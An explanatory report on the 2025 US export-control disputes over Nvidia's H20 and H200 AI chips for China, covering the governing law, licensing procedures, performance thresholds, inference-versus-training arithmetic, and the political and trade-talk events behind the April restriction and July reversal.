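# The fights over Nvidia H20 and H200 chip sales to China in 2025

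## How Washington controls AI chip exports, and where the H20 and H200 stood

The H20 and H200 are AI chips from Nvidia, whose chips run most of the world's AI models. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market and kept its speed just under the limits that the US government set in 2023. The H200 is a much faster chip of the same Hopper generation, which Nvidia sold around the world but the US barred from China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China by requiring a license for them. It lifted the block in July and in August asked for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved H200 sales to China as well, while Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying.

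In the US, China hawks and AI safety advocates opposed the sales together. The hawks want the US to restrict China's access to technology and capital for security reasons. The safety advocates work to reduce large-scale harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. From July through December 2025, both groups lost every decision on the H20 and H200, though the administration withheld Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. By early December 2026, Nvidia had stopped the sales and Congress was close to legislating. Two older questions shaped the fight: who in Washington decides what may be exported, and which chip features the rules measure.

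### What the law lets the executive do

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given country or buyer. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licenses. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, describes the President's authority under ECRA as broad and notes that the act, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiration date, so the President doesn't need Congress to renew it.

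Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), the President "shall control" exports, and the Secretary of Commerce does the daily work in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary keeps the list of controlled items, requires licenses for them, attaches conditions, creates exceptions, and can suspend or revoke licenses. Anyone who willfully ships without a required license faces up to 20 years in prison.

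Congress set out the purposes of these powers in a statement of policy that both supporters and opponents of chip sales to China can cite. The executive may restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, but only as far as necessary and after weighing the cost to the US economy. The statement also commits the country to technological leadership, which requires American firms to be competitive abroad. Congress also acknowledged in it that controls by one country alone work less well on goods that foreigners can supply.

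The act requires the government to refuse a license only in narrow cases, such as when the export would significantly harm the US defense industrial base. It also bars any fee for submitting, processing or considering an application, a ban that became awkward in August 2025. Outside checks are limited. Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement that agencies propose a rule and take comments before adopting it, and from the chapter of administrative law under which people normally sue over such decisions. A constitutional claim might still reach a court. The President must notify one committee in each chamber before amending the regulations and explain the reasons, but does not need either committee's approval.

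Outsiders can learn even less about individual licenses. Applications and decisions stay confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them serves the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand the files, but the committee cannot publish confidential ones unless its full membership decides to. Congress gets 30 days' notice before certain licenses are issued for countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism, but China is not on that list.

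### How the departments decide an application

*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out what happens if Nvidia applies to ship a controlled chip to a Chinese cloud company. BIS has nine days to check the application and approve it, signal a denial, or send it to the other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. AI chips are controlled for "regional stability", which particularly concerns Defense and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection.

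If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair considers their views and decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days. The head of a dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes within 11 days. A department that still disagrees has five more days to appeal to the President. The overall deadline for resolving an application or referring it to the President is 90 days. Several kinds of delay don't count toward the 90 days, including time spent checking the buyer and delays the applicant agrees to.

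So the Defense Department can slow a sale to China and make the President take personal responsibility for it, but it cannot veto the sale. The chair of the Operating Committee is a career official at Commerce, which also receives the application. Little of the argument becomes public. In an article carried by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, a former chair described a closed-door process that leaves companies struggling to tell which deals are worth pursuing.

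Officials assess license applications under a review policy. Under a "presumption of denial," they deny the application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while "case-by-case review" means weighing the facts of the deal without it. The review policy affects the outcome more than any of the deadlines do, and BIS can change it by amending its own regulations.

### Control by private letter

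The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can sometimes impose a license requirement without publishing a rule. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department may tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export requires a license, and BIS regulations repeat this power in their section on supercomputers and advanced chips. Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. *Trade Compliance Flash*, published by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, explains that a BIS official privately informs a company of an unacceptable risk, such as diversion of the goods to a forbidden user. The company then needs a license for the transactions in the letter, but its competitors don't unless BIS sends them letters too.

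The government had used this tool on Nvidia before 2025. In October 2023, BIS published new chip limits due to take effect in mid-November. On October 23, the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its data center chips above the main threshold, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls Effective Immediately* (2023). Investors learned of this the next day from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The public also learned of the April 2025 requirement for the H20 from company filings, which Export Compliance Daily covered in *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

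A letter lets the government impose a control quickly, before buyers have time to stockpile. The drawback is that a control imposed this way has had no public hearing, so the government has published no reasoning that it would have to explain away if it later changed its mind.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It cited military uses, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and faster battlefield decisions, as well as mass surveillance. The controls covered only chips that both reached 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial.

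That test covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the link alone. Its A100 chip, at about 4,990 on the speed measure and 600 gigabytes a second, met both. Nvidia made a version called the A800 with the same processing speed and a link of 400 gigabytes a second, which it could sell in China without a license. It also slowed the link on its next flagship, the H100, and called that version the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers commonly use for training. For part of 2023, Chinese companies could therefore lawfully buy a chip that had slower links and less memory than the H200 but matched the raw AI speed of that chip, which officials in Washington argued over two years later.

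The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS wrote that it had learned that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could be nearly as capable of training AI models as those that were. The new rule dropped the link-speed condition, so processing speed alone was now enough to subject a chip to controls. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed, according to the *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

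Even with the link condition removed, buyers might have avoided the controls by buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which relates a chip's speed to its silicon area. It also began requiring companies headquartered in China to get a license for these chips even for data centers in third countries. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from May 2026 kept that requirement in force.

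### Measuring the two chips

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. In the regulation the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS counts "multiply-accumulate" steps in trillions per second. In each such step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so a chip's advertised speed already includes it.

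Multiplying by bit length makes speeds comparable across different kinds of arithmetic. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's score varies by mode, BIS uses the highest. BIS doesn't count the doubling in speed that manufacturers often advertise, which chips reach only by skipping zeros in the data.

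The H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 does about 989 trillion, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, or 6.7 times the H20's.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon made with non-flat transistors. The H20 and H200 both use Nvidia's Hopper die, which measures about 814 square millimeters, so the H20's performance density is about 2.9 and the H200's is about 19.4. Circuits the manufacturer has disabled still count toward the area, so a large die with many of its arithmetic circuits disabled has a low performance density.

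In 2023, BIS set four tests for chips, divided into two tiers. A chip that meets either test in the upper tier, 3A090.a, is in the most tightly controlled class. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models.

- **Upper tier, TPP of 4,800 or more.** The H200 exceeds this more than three times over. The H20 reaches about half.
- **Upper tier, TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.** The H200 meets both parts. The H20 is fast enough to qualify, but its density is only half the figure.
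- **Lower tier, TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92.** The H20's density falls squarely inside the range, and it escapes only because its TPP is 32 points too low. The H200 is above the range.
- **Lower tier, TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.** The H20 escapes on density, by about 9%. The H200 is again above the range.

The H20's speed was just over 1% below one limit, and its large die kept it under the density limit. At the same speed, a die of 740 square millimeters or less would have put it over the density limit. These margins strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to fit the regulation, which was legal.

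The lower tier was also less restrictive than it looks, because BIS created an exception for data center chips in that tier. The exporter notifies BIS, waits 25 days, and may ship to China if the government does not object. A slightly faster H20 would have had to go through that procedure, but the actual H20 needed no permission under the published rule. For the H200, Nvidia needed a license and faced a presumption of denial. The presumption lasted until January 2026, when BIS moved chips that met its new criteria to case-by-case review, according to Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The license requirement remained, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

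### Why a slow chip can still be a good one

TPP measures only part of what makes a chip useful. The table compares the H20 with the H200 and the H100, the flagship before the H200. The figures are Nvidia's nominal ones for the main server version of each chip.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
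| Link speed to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing speed, but its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is almost a fifth higher. It also has more memory and an equally fast link to other chips. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, and its only advantage is its memory.

How much this matters depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. In training, a developer makes a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, after each batch. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions.

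A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. To generate each token (a word or piece of one) for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. That takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second, compared with about 48 for the H100 and 69 for the H200. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. Its processors are idle nearly all the time while data is read from memory, so making them faster would hardly help.

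Training is limited by arithmetic rather than memory, because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token of training text. At full speed, training this model on a trillion tokens would take a single H20 about 90 years and a single H200 about 13.5 years. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results, which is why BIS cared about link speed in 2022.

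The H200 is also far ahead in inference when a service is busy. A cloud company can serve many users together, and they share each reading of the parameters. By the same rough arithmetic, the H20 runs out of processing speed at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H200 can serve about 200. Long conversations reduce this advantage because the chip has to reread its stored data on each one, which uses memory bandwidth. Developers also now train models by having them write many attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones, so much of the computing in that kind of training is inference.

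Neither of the published rules limited memory bandwidth. In 2022 BIS expressly excluded traffic between a chip and its working memory from the link-speed test, and in 2023 it dropped the test. BIS explained its 2023 thresholds mainly in terms of training. Nvidia responded with a chip that was poor at training but, for a modest number of users, better at inference than the H100, which Washington had barred.

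## January to April 2025: the H20 comes under a license requirement

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivaled the leading American ones. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which writes out its working, often at length, before answering. Such models need much more inference than earlier ones, and the H20, the chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, was best at inference. Donald Trump took office the same day R1 was released and ordered a review of the export control system. Members of Congress who wanted tighter controls now had a new argument to present to the officials conducting the review.

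### DeepSeek and the letters from Congress

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, led the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Within ten days of R1's release, they wrote to Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, asking him to consider export controls on the H20 and similarly sophisticated chips, and to crack down on chips designed for inference as well as those for training. They published the letter in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

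Two senators from opposite parties followed on February 3 with a letter to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary. Warren and Hawley (2025) called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers for the year that officials took to stop sales of the H800, Nvidia's earlier chip for China. They wanted Lutnick to restrict the H20 before the same thing happened again. They argued that China's access to such chips would determine how fast it could deploy AI in its military and surveillance system.

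DeepSeek's disclosures supported the complaint about the H800 better than the one about the H20. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of the H20. But Allen, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, pointed out in *Written Testimony* to a House committee that the training run DeepSeek had described publicly, at a cost of about $5.6 million, used H800s. Allen added that this figure left out the earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning and all the inference, so DeepSeek may well have used H20s for some of that work. Still, the case against the H20 was a forecast, because R1 was mainly evidence about the H800, which Washington had already barred.

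Other people concluded from R1 that the controls had failed and that there was little point in tightening them. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi replied that DeepSeek's own founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip embargo as a major obstacle. Somala argued in *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that controls take one to two years to have their full effect because companies go on using the chips they bought beforehand. That is plausible, and it means that R1, released 15 months after the US barred the H800, couldn't show much about whether the 2023 rule worked. The delay also makes controls hard to judge until long after they are adopted. Somala expected an even longer delay for inference, where old chips stay useful for longer, and saw this as a reason to act on the H20 at once.

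### How good the H20 was at inference

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, put the H20 first on its list of export control requests when the White House asked for ideas for an AI plan. In its submission of March 6, Anthropic (2025) conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training but warned that it excelled at generating text. Developers need large amounts of generated text for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its good attempts. On this view, a chip sold for inference also helps to build better models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so had a commercial interest in the controls, though it was also well placed to know what such training requires.

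The claim that the H20 beat the H100 rests on memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user. For a model with 70 GB of weights (its parameters), the H20's 4.0 TB/s allows at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57 tokens a second. The H100's 3.35 TB/s allows about 48. The H20's limit is 1.19 times the H100's for a model of any size.

That is almost exactly the 20% advantage that opponents of the H20 kept quoting. Somala said the advantage holds at low batch sizes, when the chip is answering only a few users at once. *The H20 Problem*, published on April 15 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, dropped that condition and described the H20 simply as 20% faster at inference.

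The condition matters a lot because the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and its total output can't rise above about 2,100 tokens a second. The H100 serves each user slightly more slowly but has nearly seven times the processing speed, so its total output passes the H20's at about 44 users and keeps rising. A busy commercial service could easily have more users than that.

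Long prompts also favor the H100. A chip can process all the words of a prompt together, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it processes the prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it generates the reply. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the H20 would need nearly five seconds before it could begin to answer, compared with about 0.7 seconds for the H100.

The simple bound ignores the key-value cache, the stored data on earlier tokens that a chip has to reread during a conversation. Including the cache favors the H20. After loading 70 GB of weights, the H20 has 26 GB left for the cache and the H100 only 10 GB, so the H20 can hold longer conversations or more of them. But DeepSeek had found a way to shrink the cache by over 90%, and Somala acknowledged that this makes arithmetic the limit again for short and medium conversations. Memory remains the limit for very long ones, and he expected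 reasoning models and AI agents to produce many of these.

The H20 was better than the H100 at some kinds of inference and much worse at others, and the kinds it was good at were becoming more important. This is a weaker claim than "20% faster", but it is probably enough to justify concern about a chip that anyone in China could buy without a license.

It is less clear how much a ban on the H20 would achieve. If old chips stay useful for inference, as Somala's case for acting quickly assumes, then so do the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had already stockpiled. He also noted that Huawei's 910C had reached 60% of the H100's performance at inference. IFP replied that Huawei might have parts for only about a million 910Cs. On these figures, blocking the H20 would slow but not stop the growth of China's inference capacity.

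### From the Mar-a-Lago dinner to Nvidia's filing

Chinese companies expected a ban, and by early April ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP estimated that this amounted to about 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each, enough to more than double China's existing stock of H20s.

New controls had been in preparation for months and were nearly ready, according to *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). Staff cuts and senior officials' departures from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had slowed the work. On April 4, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1-million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida.

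Five days later, on April 9, Feng and Allyn reported for NPR, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House had put the controls on hold after the dinner. One source said Nvidia had promised to invest in American AI data centers. The reporters couldn't establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump on the evening of the dinner. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told them the decision was a major victory for China, which could not make enough chips of its own.

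On the same day, April 9, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China, but the public didn't learn this for almost a week. Warren, relying on the NPR report, wrote to Lutnick again to protest the pause. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a version of the letter dated April 15, when her information was already out of date.

On April 14, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the US over four years. That day the government told the company that the license requirement would last for the "indefinite future." Nvidia disclosed both notices in a securities filing on April 15, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025).

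It is unclear how to reconcile the reported hold with the April 9 notice. NPR's sources may have been wrong, or the White House may have reversed its decision within days. Both accounts could also be true if officials shelved a published rule and sent private notices instead. Nvidia's investment promises did not spare the H20 from the license requirement in April.

The dates also limit how much credit the chip's opponents can take. Warren's second letter and IFP's paper, which urged BIS to send Nvidia this kind of notice, came after the government had acted. The January and February letters and Anthropic's submission came early enough to have had some influence. But when the Commerce Department confirmed the new requirement, its spokesperson cited only the President's directive to protect national and economic security.

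### The supercomputer rationale

Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government's stated reason for the license requirement was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. The US had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, and that restriction covers chips far weaker than the H20. Officials could therefore restrict the H20 without first changing the speed limits that Nvidia had designed it to meet.

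IFP's paper is the most detailed public case that this risk was real. US rules define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, with a separate threshold for 64-bit operations. IFP put the H20 at 74 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 2,700 chips reach the 32-bit threshold. To stay below it, the three Chinese buyers would have had to split their order among almost 500 clusters, which would make little sense because large clusters are more efficient. IFP estimated that 2,700 chips in a normal layout would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the volume limit, though by that estimate a buyer could escape the definition by spreading the racks over nearly three times the space.

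IFP also argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already by training its Hunyuan-Large model on a bigger cluster than allowed. Tencent's published code for the model mentions H20s. IFP calculated that training it on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months, while DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months.

This part of the argument is shaky. Tencent's instructions for using H20s covered only fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, as IFP acknowledged. The limit of 2,700 chips also depends on measuring the H20 in the TF32 format, which gives up some precision for speed. Measuring it in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 44 trillion operations a second, would raise the limit to about 4,500 chips and cut the training time to roughly 2.5 to 5.5 months, which is less suspicious. The argument from the size of the orders is stronger,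 because 1.3 million chips would still fill almost 300 clusters at the higher limit.

After Nvidia's filing, IFP added a note to its paper saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. The filing mentions only a risk, not a violation.

### Which chips and buyers the requirement covered

The notice to Nvidia applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed to other chips, or a combination of the two. The published chip limits no longer covered either feature. Officials gave supercomputers as the reason for the notice, but it controlled the features that made the H20 good at inference. Nellis and Freifeld of Reuters explained in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that fast memory and fast links are useful in supercomputers too. IFP wanted BIS to go further and write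 memory bandwidth into a published rule, so that the control would not depend on notices to particular companies.

The requirement covered shipments to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under US arms embargoes. It also covered sales anywhere to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid it by taking delivery in a country such as Singapore.

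The Commerce Department also required licenses for the MI308, a chip that Nvidia's American rival AMD made for the Chinese market. AMD told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it expected to apply for licenses but could not be sure of getting them. A license requirement is not formally a ban, but no one outside the government knew whether officials would approve any sales. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it expected few or no approvals.

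Supporters of the restriction continued to press the issue. On April 16 the House China committee published an investigation of DeepSeek and demanded that Nvidia explain how DeepSeek had come to use its chips. In a later submission to the government, Anthropic called the H20 decision "an important step" and warned that Chinese buyers could still smuggle chips through third countries.

### What it cost Nvidia and AMD

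News reports often confused write-downs with lost sales. A write-down is a charge for chips and materials that a company has made or promised to buy but no longer expects to sell, while lost sales are revenue the company would otherwise have earned. The SiliconANGLE headline *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025), for example, described Nvidia's forecast write-down as lost sales.

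| | Nvidia (H20) | AMD (MI308) |
|---|---|---|
| Write-down forecast in April | up to about $5.5 billion | up to about $800 million |
| Write-down booked | $4.5 billion | about $800 million |
| Sales lost in the quarter when the rule began | $2.5 billion | about $700 million (forecast) |
| Further sales lost | about $8.0 billion in the next quarter (forecast) | about $800 million in the rest of 2025 (forecast) |

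Nvidia's write-down was about $1 billion below the forecast because the company reused some of the materials, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). AMD booked its charge in the second quarter of 2025. The company estimated it would lose about $1.5 billion in revenue over the whole year, according to Counterpoint Research's *AMD Revenues Up 36% YoY in Q1 2025* (2025).

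When Nvidia lost the Chinese market, it wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. IFP had also argued that stopping H20 sales would cost Nvidia little, because buyers elsewhere were competing for every chip it could make. That may have been true of future production, which Nvidia could switch to other models, but it was not true of the H20s and parts already on hand or on order.

The accounts also help explain the $16 billion in Chinese orders, which Feng and Allyn had described as purchases. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales before the requirement took effect, in the quarter that ended on April 27. It couldn't ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose $8.0 billion in sales in the next. The three amounts total $15.1 billion, close to the reported $16 billion. If these are largely the same orders, the restriction stopped roughly two-thirds of the stockpiling.

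Nvidia could afford the loss. It made a net profit of $18.8 billion in the quarter, even after the write-down, and its revenue was 69% higher than a year earlier. But it expected to lose $8.0 billion in H20 sales the next quarter, about 15% of the revenue it would otherwise have forecast.

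## May to July 2025: the administration reverses itself

On July 14, 2025, about three months after the government blocked the H20, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the chip in China again and that officials had assured it of licenses. The chip, the law and the license requirement were all unchanged, so officials only had to promise to approve the applications. *Back to the Future*, an analysis published later that month by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that the government had never followed its private letters with a published rule, so officials had no rule to withdraw.

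### Huang's campaign and his ally in the White House

In May, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure." According to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025), he said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency to 50%, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. The limits on what Nvidia could sell could explain the lost share about as well as faster Chinese development. Washington had barred Nvidia's best chips from China for much of that period, and a company that can offer only its slower products will probably lose share even if its rivals don't improve.

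In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2025), Huang said that anyone who thought banning the H20 would cut off China's ability to do AI was "deeply uninformed." The ban's supporters had mostly made the weaker claim that it would slow China down, which is harder to refute. Huang was careful not to blame Trump, who he said "really sees it." He also said Nvidia had only a handful of people in Washington, while most companies its size have hundreds.

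Nvidia had an important ally in the administration, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while still working at his investment firm. He and Huang had not met before Sacks joined the administration, but they grew close that spring, according to three unnamed people cited in The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Sacks worked to remove a Biden-era rule that would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy, and the administration rescinded it in May. He then negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips, most of them Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates.

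The restrictions on China remained. Four people told the Times that Sacks argued inside the White House that the ban helped China by diverting sales to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. His spokeswoman said he had formed his views by talking to many people, not just Huang. An Nvidia spokeswoman said the company's main contact on foreign chip sales was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The Times also counted 449 AI-related investments that Sacks still held, directly or through his firm. It suggested that wider sales of Nvidia chips would help his portfolio by expanding the AI industry, but it identified no holding that would gain specifically from H20 sales to China. His spokeswoman called the suggestion of a conflict of interest false and said he had followed the ethics rules. Sacks also made his case for the sales publicly, so readers can judge it without settling his motives.

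### Fewer hawks on the National Security Council

The White House's National Security Council staff coordinates foreign and security policy among the departments, and in a dispute over exports it can bring the Defense Department's objections to the president. It lost several China hawks that spring. In early April, Trump dismissed a group of officials, including David Feith, who oversaw technology policy, after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty. On May 1, Trump removed Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, whom the leaders of the House China committee had asked in January to consider controls on the H20. Waltz's deputy, Alex Wong, also left. Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over Waltz's job in addition to his own, and later that month the administration put more than 100 council staff on leave.

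These departures probably made the reversal easier, but they are a weak explanation by themselves. The government restricted the H20 on April 9, after Feith had left, and Rubio had been one of the Senate's leading China hawks. BIS officials also kept drafting restrictions, including, according to Rhodium, a plan to make foreign chipmakers such as Samsung seek permission to equip their factories in China and another to extend trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted one. In Rhodium's view, the administration lacked coordination between the White House, the council and BIS. Without it, an adviser with direct access to Trump could have more influence than an agency's staff.

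### Rare earths and the trade talks

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets found in cars, smartphones and weapons, and American manufacturers depended on China for them. In early April, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. Each country raised its tariffs in response to the other's until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. The U.S. government sent Nvidia its notice about the H20 on April 9, while the tariffs were still rising.

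US and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to reduce tariffs for 90 days. The truce soon weakened. BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls, and China held back export licenses for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. The US then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials.

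The two sides met again in London in June. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Washington would lift its newer restrictions once the two sides had shaken hands but would keep the controls on Nvidia's AI chips, Barchart reported. Wccftech reported that he specifically ruled out easing the limits on the H20. By late June the two sides had signed an agreement under which the US would drop its recent countermeasures once rare earth shipments began, according to Fortune (2025). China kept much of its leverage because it reportedly eased its own restrictions for only six months.

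Members of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June whether the administration planned to relax controls on advanced chips. He said it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20, which he called "a very upper-end chip." He also denied that the agreement with China was a quid pro quo.

On July 15, the day after Nvidia's announcement, Bessent told Bloomberg TV that the H20 restriction had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London." Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) presented this statement alongside the June testimony. Asked again about a quid pro quo, Bessent said everything was "part of a mosaic." Sacks likewise said the decision was part of the overall trade negotiation.

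Lutnick went further, saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to The Japan Times. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) quoted him as saying that the US had told the Chinese, as part of that deal, that it would resume sales. If so, Bessent's denial to Congress was at best misleading. The same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson complained in general terms about politicized trade.

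Bessent's phrase "negotiating chip" probably means that officials decided to use the H20 restriction as a bargaining tool after imposing it, rather than that they imposed it for that purpose. They had been preparing controls on the H20 for months, and in April they told Nvidia the reason was the risk that the chip would be used in Chinese supercomputers. Rhodium noted that no official had called the ban a bargaining tool before July.

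By bringing the H20 controls into trade talks with China, the administration broke with the traditional US practice of keeping security controls out of trade negotiations. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make such controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded." He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own exports to China if Washington was willing to trade its restrictions away. Later in July, Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report that the administration was holding back new export restrictions to protect the talks.

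### The Oval Office meeting

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10. Nvidia said he had reaffirmed the company's support for the administration's work on jobs, domestic manufacturing and American leadership in AI. It did not say that the two men had discussed the H20.

Two anonymous sources familiar with the meeting told the Times that Huang had pressed Trump to let sales restart. He argued that American chips should be the global standard and that the US was ceding a huge market to Chinese rivals, according to OODA Loop's summary, *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. The Times's November article on Sacks reported that he had joined Huang in making the case and that Trump cleared the sales before the meeting ended.

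This is hard to fit with Lutnick's version. If the US had promised China the H20 in June, Trump had less to decide on July 10. If Huang changed Trump's mind that day, officials may have added the link to magnets afterward as an explanation. Negotiators may also have held out the prospect of H20 sales without a firm commitment, leaving Trump to decide in July. That reading fits the statements best, though no public document confirms it. Trump had a reason to make a concession because of China's hold on rare earths, and Huang gave him a way to describe it as a strategy.

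A few days later, Huang told reporters in Beijing that the government had "approved for us filing licenses" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had been promised the licenses but had not yet received them, and in August the administration asked for 15% of the revenue before issuing them.

### The case for selling

Huang and Sacks based their argument on how computing platforms grow. Developers prefer to write for the chips that most people use. Their programs make those chips more useful, which attracts more buyers and then more developers. Nvidia's strongest advantage of this kind is CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Huang argued that as long as Chinese developers use CUDA, Chinese AI models, including the many released free worldwide, will run best on American hardware.

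On this view, if Nvidia leaves China, Huawei gets a large home market to itself. It can use the revenue and customer feedback to improve its chips and software, and then sell them abroad. Bessent called this prospect "a digital Belt and Road," after China's program of building infrastructure in other countries. Sales to China would also bring Nvidia profits and scale, which help pay for research in the US, and would bring the government tax revenue.

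Supporters added that the US was giving up little. Sacks called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip." Lutnick told CNBC that it was only Nvidia's "fourth best," and that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). In a longer excerpt in Quartz, he said that China was quite capable of building its own chips, so the US wanted to stay one step ahead and keep the Chinese buying.

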